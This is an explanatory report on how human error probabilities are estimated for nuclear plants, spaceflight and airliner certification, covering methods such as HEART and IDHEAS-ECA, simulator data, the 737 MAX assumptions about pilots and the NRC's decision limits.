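Another obstacle, according to Le Bot, is that data on how crews use one plant's procedures may no longer apply when the plant changes them. More general descriptions of behaviour stay valid longer but are less informative about any particular plant. EDF faced this problem when it replaced procedures for specific accidents with procedures that respond to the state of the reactor, and had to re-examine both its model and its data.

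Better records would also help with latent errors. Plants could record which equipment failures people caused and which errors affected several systems at once. PRA analysts would then have to add those shared causes to their fault trees.

Data alone cannot fix a model that leaves out the relevant action or belief. The National Academies panel cited an analysis of about 30,000 events at nuclear plants, half of which involved a unique combination of systems, components and human failures. Past events can suggest what to look for, but an analyst who considers only the combinations already on record will miss many that matter. Dougherty called the step from minor incidents to predictions about serious accidents "an intellectual minefield". Crews at Fort Calhoun and Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, but only the Three Mile Island reactor melted.

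## Have newer methods and simulator databases made the numbers firmer?

Since the 1990s, HRA specialists have become better at describing how a crew might go wrong, and they can trace more of their error rates to published data. But for rare errors in unfamiliar accidents, the probabilities still depend mostly on judgment. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, count about fifty HRA methods worldwide and explain that developers made little use of measured error rates because such data were scarce and often did not fit the methods' categories.

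### Searching for situations that mislead a crew

The project that the NRC began at Brookhaven in 1992 led to a method called ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). An ATHEANA analyst starts with an unsafe action, such as stopping an emergency pump, and looks for circumstances in which a competent crew would think it was right. Experts then estimate how often those circumstances arise and how likely the crew is to take the unsafe action when they do.

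Suppose a pressure gauge reads too high in one accident in 100, and half of all crews would then stop a pump they need. This situation adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the human error probability (HEP).

ATHEANA therefore partly addresses Dougherty's criticism that analysts ignored what crews believe. It does less to make the numbers firmer, because a plant may have records of how often its gauges fail, but the 0.5 is an expert's opinion.

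### Rechecking HEART's multipliers

In HEART, the analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a nominal HEP, and then adjusts the HEP for any of 38 adverse conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, M, and the analyst judges what proportion of it, a, applies. The HEP is then multiplied by (M − 1) × a + 1. Unfamiliarity with a task has a maximum of 17, so the HEP is multiplied by 2.6 if the analyst chooses 10 per cent and by 9 if they choose 50 per cent.

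Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and other sources. They accepted only studies with at least ten people per condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable error data. Only 180 papers, less than 1%, qualified. The company of Williams, who created HEART, paid for part of the review.

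They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, raised six and added two:

| Condition | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Lost sleep, per 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Each unnecessary extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, per ten years from 25 to 85 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Distraction or interruption | – | 4 |
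| Time of day, from best to worst | – | 2.4 |

Bell and Williams also kept multipliers that had no new evidence in their favour, as long as nothing had contradicted them. One of these is for a conflict between short-term and long-term aims, which they say nobody had studied systematically. Some of the revisions also rest on little evidence. For example, the only new study of surplus team members was about driving tests, which people failed 1.29 times as often when an extra person was present.

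The largest revision, for inconsistent displays, multiplies the old value by 2.5. The analyst's choice between 10 and 50 per cent for unfamiliarity changes the human error probability by a factor of 3.5, and a literature review can't determine the right choice for a particular plant.

A parallel check of HEART's nominal human error probabilities covered about 35,000 papers and yielded 175 usable sources. These supported most of the values, but important gaps remained at the lowest and highest probabilities.

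### How IDHEAS-ECA builds an error probability

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single HRA model or guidance on when to use each existing one. The staff responded with a family of methods called IDHEAS. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) sets out the version for general use in risk assessments. It also covers work that older methods were not designed for, such as setting up portable equipment outside the control room after an extreme event.

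The analyst divides a task among five mental and social functions. Each has a lowest HEP, which applies when nothing makes the function harder:

| Function | What people have to do | Lowest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice an alarm or gather information | 0.0001 |
| Understanding | Work out what the information means | 0.001 |
| Decision-making | Choose or plan a response | 0.001 |
| Action execution | Carry out the response | 0.0001 |
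| Coordination between teams | Share information, resources and authority | 0.001 |

A control room crew working alone needs only the first four, so its lowest total is about 0.0022. SPAR-H gives 0.011 for a nominal diagnosis and action, which is five times as high. But SPAR-H's values assume ordinary conditions, while the NRC's are the best that a crew with checking and supervision can achieve.

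IDHEAS-ECA has 20 PSFs, which the NRC calls performance influencing factors. Three of them set the base HEP for a function: how unfamiliar the situation is, how incomplete or unreliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If the key information is misleading, for example, the value for understanding is 0.3. When more than one of the three applies, the analyst combines their values as the probability that at least one causes a failure:

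B = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)

Each of the other 17 factors has a weight, w, which is the error rate with the factor present divided by the rate without it. The HEP for the function is then:

HEP = B × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

R accounts for recovery and stays at 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. Finally, the analyst again calculates the probability that at least one function fails, and adds the probability that the crew does everything correctly but too slowly.

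In one NRC example, a reactor has lost all its feedwater. The crew has about 20 minutes to start cooling the core by pumping in water and releasing it through relief valves, the same option the Davis-Besse crew put off.

| Function | Base HEP | Weight | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 (several signals to follow) | 1 | 0.003 |
| Understanding | 0.001 (lowest value) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Decision-making | 0.001 (lowest value) | 1.2 for anxiety | 0.0012 |
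| Action execution | 0.001 (many steps) | 3 for urgency | 0.003 |

The combined HEP is 0.0082, and the chance of running out of time adds only 0.00005. If the analyst decides the procedure has "a few" steps instead of "many", the total falls to 0.0055.

The NRC compares this result with 0.02 from SPAR-H and with 0.013, the geometric mean of ten values from industry PRAs. These are all estimates, so their rough agreement does not show that any of them is right. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the SPAR-H analysts considered the need to act obvious and estimated only the action, leaving out diagnosis. For the action alone, IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.003, about a seventh of the SPAR-H value.

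The calculated chance of running out of time can depend heavily on the distribution assumed for the time available. In another example, the median time a crew needs is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30, with 95th percentiles of 24 and 35 minutes. If both times follow lognormal distributions, the crew runs out of time with probability 0.0029. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile, the probability is 0.025, nearly nine times as high. The two distributions for the time available differ mainly in how often the crew gets much less time than usual, and few plants would have the data to check that.

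### How much of IDHEAS-ECA comes from data?

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* sorts published error data into 27 tables. Twenty tables cover one PSF each, and the other seven cover topics such as the lowest HEPs, combinations of factors, dependence and recovery. The data come from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments. Xing and colleagues say the uncertainty in conventional methods was sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable.

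A sceptical reader can look in this collection for the evidence behind a weight. But the collection also includes expert judgments about nuclear tasks, so some of the documented numbers are estimates rather than measurements.

The NRC staff turned the tables into HEPs and weights using the data available in July 2019. They trusted systematic plant records most and laboratory experiments on students least, and filled gaps by interpolation and judgment. When the literature showed that a factor harmed performance but not how much it raised the error rate, they entered a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2.

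Many of the gaps concern teamwork and work processes, which critics of the older methods thought especially important. Simulator research supports the critics. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) reports from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that bad teamwork does more harm as tasks become more complex. A placeholder raises the HEP by at most 20 per cent, whereas SPAR-H multiplies an action's HEP by 5 if work processes are poor. The NRC acknowledges that the true effects could be larger or smaller than the placeholders.

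IDHEAS-ECA gives no standard values for recovery. For a related method, experts estimated that recovery reduces the HEP by a factor of 2 to 20, but only for licensed crews following well-practised procedures in a control room. The NRC staff thought it too early to apply those figures more widely, so the analyst has to choose a number and justify it.

### Should the effects add or multiply?

The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the basis for the IDHEAS-ECA formula. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed earlier methods and interviewed eight developers and researchers. None of the earlier methods divided performance shaping factors into some that set a base human error probability and others that modify it. The evidence neither supported this division nor ruled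 it out.

Most of the older methods multiply the effects of their factors, which their developers generally explained as historical convention. One developer of a decision-tree method said its numbers had no real basis and that THERP's probabilities had served as an example.

The choice of rule can change the HEP a great deal. In the earlier SPAR-H example, multipliers of 10, 2 and 5 gave an HEP of 0.50. The IDHEAS-ECA rule for weights combines the same numbers into 1 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 15 instead of 100, which gives an HEP of 0.15.

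Baweja and colleagues found that experiments on combined conditions, such as heat and noise, generally supported adding the separate effects together, but most of these experiments tested only one or two factors. The people they interviewed disagreed about whether factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. HEART's developer knew of no consistent evidence that they do, while a developer of NARA, a version of HEART for nuclear plants, recalled data in which they did. Baweja and colleagues recommend new experiments, possibly with three factors at a time.

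Addition can also produce probabilities above 1. Baweja and colleagues combined the three largest weights for each function with a range of base values, giving 3,671 cases per function. The result was above 1 in 2 per cent of cases for coordination between teams and in 86 per cent for understanding, and the highest result was about 48. (Their main text gives a different range, from about 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.) These cases are extreme by design, and an analyst can treat any result above 1 as certain failure, but then a bad situation can get the same probability as a much worse one. The laboratory recommends an S-shaped correction that keeps situations in order of severity.

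### Do trained analysts now agree?

At an NRC workshop in 2019, six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software to calculate human error probabilities (HEPs) for work with portable equipment. They skipped the early steps, in which an analyst studies the accident and breaks down the task. According to the NRC, the exercise was "neither verification nor validation" and showed only that people could use the tables and software to get a number.

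A related method had a more demanding test. IDHEAS At-Power, which the NRC developed with the Electric Power Research Institute, defines 15 ways a crew can fail, each with a decision tree. The probabilities at the ends of the branches are expert estimates. In *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (2016), Liao, Morrow and colleagues gave four teams of analysts two days' training, the same information and access to the same operator. The researchers acted as a fifth team. They did not show the other teams the probabilities in the trees, so those teams could not choose a branch to get a preferred answer.

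For three of the five HFEs, the highest estimate was about ten times the lowest. The spread was about a hundredfold for isolating a leaking steam generator, which every team considered the easiest task, and about a thousandfold for reducing the reactor's pressure after an electrical fire had led to a coolant leak.

Liao and colleagues traced many of the differences to particular choices. For example, one team counted the same missing cue under two kinds of failure, and another misinterpreted some of the performance shaping factors. For one human failure event, two teams chose the same branches and so got the same human error probability. The method made disagreements easier to find, but the teams still disagreed despite training and a common structure.

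The researchers could check only two of the HFEs against real crews, using results from an earlier NRC study of American crews in a simulator. All but one of the estimates fell within the range consistent with the crew data, and that one was slightly too low. But the range was very wide because the sample was small and no crew in it had failed.

### How many simulator runs would it take?

Suppose crews attempt an action n times, and each attempt fails independently with probability p. The probability that no attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the HEP, which is about 3/n when n is large.

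| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the HEP |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 0.012 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

To show that an HEP is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 comparable attempts with no failures. If one attempt fails, they need about 4,700.

Bye describes the same problem at Halden. When all 14 of 14 crews succeed, nobody can tell whether the HEP is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, although seven failures out of seven would be strong evidence that the HEP is high.

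Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new results, shows why. Suppose an analyst starts with an HEP of 0.01 and treats it as equivalent to half an error in 50 earlier attempts. After 14 successes, the estimate is 0.5/64, or about 0.008, barely changed. After seven failures in seven attempts, it is 7.5/57, or about 0.13. Simulators can thus reveal that an estimate is far too low much more easily than they can confirm that a low estimate is right.

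Between 2002 and 2018, Halden researchers observed more than 60 crews in over 250 simulator runs, using more than 30 scenarios. Even if every run had tested the same action and no crew had failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.012, slightly above SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take about 190 years.

Routine training offers many more attempts, because operators have to practise anyway. The NRC collects results from American training simulators in a database called SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application). The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects simulator data with a framework called HuREX. SACADA records whether a crew's performance was satisfactory, unsatisfactory or different from the training objective, and the NRC counts unsatisfactory results as errors. Unlike incident reports, such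 records include successes, so analysts can calculate an error rate.

That rate is not necessarily the HEP needed for a PRA. A crew can miss a training objective and still cool the core in time. Pooling thousands of attempts can also hide the difficult cases. Suppose 2,900 attempts are routine, with an HEP of 0.0005, and 100 involve a misleading gauge, with an HEP of 0.05. The expected total is 6.45 errors in 3,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.002. This is about four times the HEP for the routine attempts and about 1/23 of the HEP for those with the misleading gauge. Separating the two groups avoids this error but leaves only 100 attempts for estimating the HEP with the misleading gauge, which matters more.

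NRC staff want to use Bayesian updating to bring new data into IDHEAS-ECA, as the agency already does for equipment failures. In the 2022 version, the base human error probabilities and weights were still single numbers with no uncertainty ranges.

### What simulators measure well

Simulators are more useful for small tasks that researchers can repeat quickly. At Halden, researchers freeze the simulated plant, ask an operator to identify or verify something, and record the answer and the time taken. They have used these "micro-tasks" to compare traditional control boards with tablet displays at an American training simulator. In Bye's preliminary results, the type of task mattered as much as the type of display. The digital displays did not increase error rates, and operators could do some comparisons and calculations better with them.

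Experiments like these could eventually replace some of THERP's oldest evidence, such as the 1958 study of naval petty officers reading meters. These experiments test a task without the accident that would surround it, so the analyst still has to adjust the result for circumstances. Bye expects full simulator exercises to help with those adjustments, but mainly by showing how crews get into difficulty. The effect of a single PSF is hard to measure in such an exercise because the factors interact and one may compensate for another.

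Analysts have also learned from full exercises what to look for. Halden crews differed widely even in accidents that their procedures covered. They had most trouble when instruments failed or the procedures did not fit the situation, and Bye warns that the fit is likely to get worse after the first hour of an emergency. Analysts who assume that the crew will just follow the procedure will miss errors that come from having to interpret it. Bye says that data cannot replace HRA methods, except "maybe" in well-defined situations.

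## How have aircraft and spacecraft assessments treated human error?

NASA estimates the probability that astronauts will make a fatal mistake, although it has very few flights to learn from. Airlines fly millions of times a year, but manufacturers seeking approval for a new airliner have mostly assumed that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, without estimating how often they won't. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed that people can die when that assumption is wrong.

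### How NASA chose its methods

A 1969 NASA directive required hazard analyses for crewed spaceflight to cover human failures, but numerical estimates came much later. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a congressional committee concluded that NASA could not direct its Shuttle resources effectively without estimating the probabilities of failure. NASA began its probabilistic risk assessment work in 1988.

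Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, compared HRA methods on 17 attributes and recommended four for NASA's use:

| Method | Main attractions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Guides most steps, including task analysis, dependence and recovery; many experienced American analysts | Designed for nuclear plants |
| CREAM | General-purpose; standard lists of mental activities and errors help analysts reach the same answer | No procedure for dependence or recovery |
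| NARA | Improves on HEART; allows for long tasks; draws on a large error database | Nobody had yet applied it, and the database was neither public nor independently assessed |
| SPAR-H | Works for rough or detailed estimates; used for over 70 American reactors | Little guidance on finding the possible errors |

NASA wanted this list to contain methods it could use immediately, and American analysts had to know them already because export controls restricted the spacecraft designs to US citizens. Chandler and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions ruled out some very good methods. Eight of the specialists involved had created HRA methods, and three of the six authors worked at the laboratory that produced SPAR-H. The list shows which methods experienced analysts found practical, but it doesn't show which one best predicts astronauts' errors.

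All four methods come from nuclear power or borrow from methods that do, so Chandler and colleagues advised caution. The methods' error rates may not hold in space, astronauts work on different time scales from reactor crews, and the PSFs leave out weightlessness. When tools and people float, securing them adds steps to every job. On long missions, astronauts' muscles weaken, and they may sleep badly and find it hard to concentrate. An analyst has to work out how each of these effects relates to PSFs defined for a control room.

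Chandler and colleagues considered a PRA of every ground maintenance process impractical, so they suggested that analysts there identify likely errors and their causes without estimating probabilities. NASA prefers first to design an error out, then to make it rarer, then to help people notice and correct it, and finally to limit the harm.

### Crew errors in the Space Shuttle assessment

*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) puts the mean probability of losing the vehicle and its crew at 1 in 85 per mission, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 123 and 1 in 59. The largest contributor, at 31 per cent, was damage from small meteoroids and orbital debris. Crew error during the return to Earth came fourth, with a probability of 1 in 1,220, or 7 per cent of the total. These were errors of commission late in the descent, such as letting the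 Shuttle sink too fast at landing. *The Importance of HRA in Human Space Flight* (Hamlin, 2010) attributes about 12 per cent of the risk to human error as a whole.

If crews never made a fatal error during the descent, the total risk would fall only from 1 in 85 to about 1 in 91. Eliminating debris strikes instead would reduce it to about 1 in 123. But Hamlin and colleagues assumed highly trained astronauts when they estimated the risk from crew error, and they warned that this risk could easily increase. They advised NASA to maintain its training and procedures for the last stages of flight.

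The analysts calculated the Shuttle crew's error probability with CREAM, then used Bayesian updating to combine it with results from real landings and simulators. This lowered the estimate from 1 in 910 to 1 in 1,220. The real landings alone could not have supported such a low figure. The Shuttle had returned safely from 127 of its first 129 missions, and 127 landings without a fatal error give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 in 43 on the probability of such an error. The estimate therefore also depends on CREAM and on simulator landings, which pilots fly without having just spent eleven days in weightlessness.

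Hamlin and colleagues also compared their total, 1 in 85, with the flight record of two losses in 129 missions, or about 1 in 65, and considered the two close. But with only two losses, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18, so many other estimates would also have agreed with the record. The comparison also doesn't test the crew's share of the total.

The assessment left out spacewalks and did not explicitly model work on the ground, although some equipment failure rates included failures that ground staff had caused. As with maintenance errors in nuclear PRAs, the 12 per cent may therefore understate how much of the risk came from people.

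### Predicting errors on a spacecraft that has not flown

There is even less data on human error in spaceflight than in nuclear power because so few people fly in space. Hamlin adds that nobody had properly defined the factors that affect performance in space, so analysts could not be sure which circumstances to record. Nuclear researchers can draw on routine simulator training, but no simulator on the ground can reproduce months of weightlessness.

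A new spacecraft has no operating record. DeMott and Bigler's *Human Reliability Assessments* describes how NASA analysts handled this in 2016 for Orion, the capsule meant to take astronauts back to the Moon. They first gave each action a rough, pessimistic HEP, using a THERP-based table that accounted for the time available and the working conditions. They then made more detailed estimates for the errors that contributed most to the risk, using a version of CREAM to which they had added THERP's treatment of dependence and uncertainty.

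To choose the PSFs, the analysts interviewed astronauts, flight directors and control room staff about earlier programmes. They assumed that Orion crews would have training and procedures as thorough as those for the Shuttle. This is reasonable if NASA prepares crews as it did before, but the interviews cannot show whether it will. DeMott and Bigler say analysts will have to check the assumptions once the real procedures exist.

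Orion's analysts also faced too many possible errors to list, because the displays and controls existed only as designs. They included only actions that a person must perform for the mission to survive a given failure. This method covers omissions well, but it could easily miss errors of commission, such as an Orion equivalent of the crew error that ranked highest in the Shuttle assessment.

NASA has also included HRA in its risk assessment of the International Space Station. Separately from any PRA, NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft require programme managers to conduct a human error analysis, but do not specify how. Null, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) wrote *Guidance for Human Error Analysis (HEA)* for that work.

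### How an assumption about pilots changes the requirements for equipment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can use it. The manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and puts each failure into a severity class according to its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The class then determines how rare the failure has to be. These are the customary limits:

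| Class | Typical effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

For a catastrophic failure there is a further condition, that no single fault may be enough to cause it.

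Pilots affect a failure's severity class because they can stop the failure from becoming an accident. If the manufacturer assumes that they will notice the problem and correct it in time, the failure only gives them more work. It is then classed as major instead of catastrophic, and the equipment is allowed to fail 10,000 times as often.

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the pilots respond wrongly. To keep such crashes below one in a billion flight hours, the pilots must respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 failures. SPAR-H's nominal HEP is ten times that limit for a simple action and 110 times that limit for diagnosis and action together. A manufacturer who assumes a correct response is in effect using an HEP of 1 in 10,000 or less, without having to state or justify it.

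### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a single sensor showed too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. They could also cut off electric power to the tail with two switches between the seats.

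The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's safety assessment after the crashes. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), Boeing put unintended MCAS operation in normal flight in the major class. It assumed that pilots would:

- readily recognise the movement, from the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path
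- counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength
- act immediately to relieve the force on the controls
- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutoff switches.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA told manufacturers in a flight test guide to assume the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the control forces.

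Boeing did test pilots' response in a flight simulator. Engineers moved the simulated tail as MCAS would, and pilots judged how serious the result was. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots had none of the distractions the fault would create in the real aircraft. The captain's control column would shake to warn of a stall, and warnings would show that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazard, but kept its hazard class the same.

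### What the crews faced

Three crews are known to have faced this fault. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the captain's control column shook from take-off to landing. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutoff switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely with manual trim.

A different crew took the same aircraft on its next flight, on 29 October 2018. The left sensor again read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push with the switches on the control wheel, but they did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

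In November 2018 the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutoff switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the tail was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, two short electric trim movements indicated that the power was back on. MCAS activated again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

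The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since investigators learned of them because of the crashes. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, two failures would be expected only after about 20,000 such faults, and the 737 MAX had been in service for less than two years.

FAA researchers had already warned in 1996 that secondary alerts in some aircraft could make it hard for a crew to identify the original failure. The NTSB also compared the crashes with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew could not connect a series of failure messages with blocked airspeed sensors or with the right procedure.

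In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to require the same of other airliner manufacturers and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The remaining recommendations were to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write those methods into FAA rules, set standards for systems that show pilots what to do first, and require such systems on airliners.

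### What has changed since the crashes

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. A month after the FAA cleared it to return, Congress passed a certification law that addresses, among other things, the FAA's reliance on manufacturers' employees to approve designs. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the law as a turn away from earlier efforts to streamline certification.

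The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (U.S. Congress, 2020) gave the FAA two years to write rules for significant changes to existing airliner designs. A manufacturer must consider "realistic pilot response times" and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind its assessment. The FAA must also ensure appropriate review of any change that leads to a failure classed as major or worse, which would have included MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020), new airliner designs also need a central alerting system to help pilots prioritize warnings.

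The law also ordered an expert review of assumptions about pilots, including how quickly they respond to several conflicting alerts and how training differs between countries. By then, the need for better safety assessments was widely accepted, and a special committee had found that the assessments could better consider how people and machines interact (FAA, 2022).

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) found that, more than four years after the first 737 MAX crash, there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in hazard assessments. It recommended that industry write a method and that tests cover each system both alone and together with the rest of the cockpit. The association's members would have to follow any such method, so they had an interest in writing it themselves.

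In August 2024, the FAA published new rules for safety assessments, *System Safety Assessments*. NIST's catalogue entry, *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B*, says the rules were meant to make the requirements more comprehensive and consistent, and dates the accompanying guidance to three days later. But Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to have revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

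Manufacturers have written some of the missing methods. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2024 publication on predicting flight crew errors and a December 2025 one on choosing representative pilots for tests. GAMA's description of the first covers finding possible errors, judging their severity and validating the results, but does not mention estimating how likely the errors are. The reforms have mainly pushed manufacturers to justify their assumptions better rather than replace them with human error probabilities.

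### Would a probability have caught the problem?

The best argument for putting a number on the pilots' response is that almost any plausible HEP would have looked alarming. The table below applies SPAR-H to that response, again assuming that MCAS acts wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours and that a wrong response destroys the aircraft. SPAR-H was not designed for pilots, so the results are only illustrative.

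| Analyst's view of the situation | HEP | Crashes per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault, with the best rating for training, procedures, ergonomics and work processes | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Obvious fault, everything else nominal | 0.002 | 20 |
| Conflicting alerts, high stress, barely enough time | 0.50 | 5,000 |

Even on the most favourable view, the crash rate exceeds the limit of one per billion hours. The analyst would also have had to record the ratings, and an FAA reviewer could have asked why the fault would be obvious.

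But if the sensor fault occurred only once in a million hours, each result would be ten times lower, and the most favourable view would pass. A manufacturer has a strong reason to prefer that view, and trained HRA analysts without that incentive have differed by factors of ten to a thousand. The NTSB also cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found that no method was available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

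A more basic objection is that Boeing's assessment left out the other alerts. An analyst who received Boeing's description of the hazard would have estimated how often pilots mishandle a runaway stabiliser, without accounting for the shaking controls and disagreeing instruments. The 250-fold difference between the second and third rows depends on knowing about those alerts. Finding them required tracing the sensor fault through the whole cockpit, which can be done without probabilities.

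Setting the HEP to 1 would have avoided the argument over its value. It would also have shown that the aircraft's survival depended on the pilots whenever one sensor failed, and that the failure therefore belonged in the catastrophic class. But regulators cannot apply this rule to every failure, because pilots do handle many serious ones, such as the loss of an engine, and few designs would pass if assessments gave no credit for the pilots' response.

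A realistic simulator test would probably have been more useful than a calculated HEP. If 30 per cent of crews mishandled the fault with all its alerts, the chance of ten crews in a row handling it correctly would be only about 3 per cent. But ten successes would not have justified the major class, because Boeing would have needed about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that crews fail less than once in 10,000 attempts.

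## What do regulators do with numbers this uncertain?

The NRC compares risk estimates with numerical limits, but does not let the comparison decide a case by itself. Suppose the owner of a plant wants to test a valve less often than its licence requires. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, such a change should:

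- comply with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption
- preserve defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection
- leave sufficient safety margins
- increase the risk only slightly, if at all
- come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

HEPs directly affect only the fourth condition. The second, defence in depth, is there partly to cover what a PRA may have missed. The NRC regards it as a way to allow for uncertainty about equipment and people, including kinds of failure nobody has foreseen.

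The agency chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing. It could instead have let owners remove any protection not needed to meet the legal minimum for safety.

### The numerical limits

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency | How NRC staff treat the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 per million years of operation | They consider it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
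| 1 to 10 per million years | They consider it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 100 per million years |
| More than 10 per million years | They do not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby.

The NRC describes the lines between these ranges as "intentionally blurry". Its staff examine a request more closely as the result approaches a line. An owner whose result is over a line can still argue that the analysis was pessimistic or left out some benefits.

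### How one rating can change the answer

Suppose that in the earlier pipe-break example an automatic system opens the valves, rather than an operator, and that it fails one time in 1,000. The owner wants to replace it with an operator. The pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the pump works 999 times in 1,000, so the increase in core damage frequency is 0.001 × 0.999 × (HEP − 0.001) per year.

An analyst applies SPAR-H to the operator's diagnosis and action, and rates everything as nominal except the time available for diagnosis:

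| Time for diagnosis | HEP | Increase per million years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | 0.002 | 0.998 | Lowest |
| Nominal | 0.011 | 9.98 | Middle |
| Barely adequate | 0.101 | 99.8 | Highest |

Each change of rating moves the request into a different range. If the diagnosis normally takes 20 minutes, an estimate of 29 minutes available gets the nominal rating, while 31 minutes counts as extra time. A two-minute difference in an uncertain estimate therefore changes the calculated increase tenfold.

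The limits also apply to mean values, but SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis is a median. Using the mean of about 0.027 calculated earlier raises the middle result from 9.98 to about 27 per million years, well over the limit.

But the owner would probably struggle to get this request approved even if the analyst chose the most favourable rating. The NRC prefers engineered systems for safety functions and may consider it excessive to replace one with a human action. It also asks whether a change would create an important new human action that the owner cannot show to be highly reliable. The owner would need about 1,500 attempts without a failure to show by testing that the HEP is below 0.002. A reviewer could therefore object to the change without deciding which of the three ratings is right.

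### Screening values

Studying every possible human error in detail would take too long, so analysts begin with deliberately high HEPs, called screening values. In its good-practice guide, the NRC recommends going no lower than these:

| When people make the error | One error | Several errors in the same accident sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| While responding to it | 0.1 | 0.05 |

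The joint values are half the single ones because they assume high dependence. If an accident sequence is unimportant even with these values, the analyst can usually skip further analysis of it.

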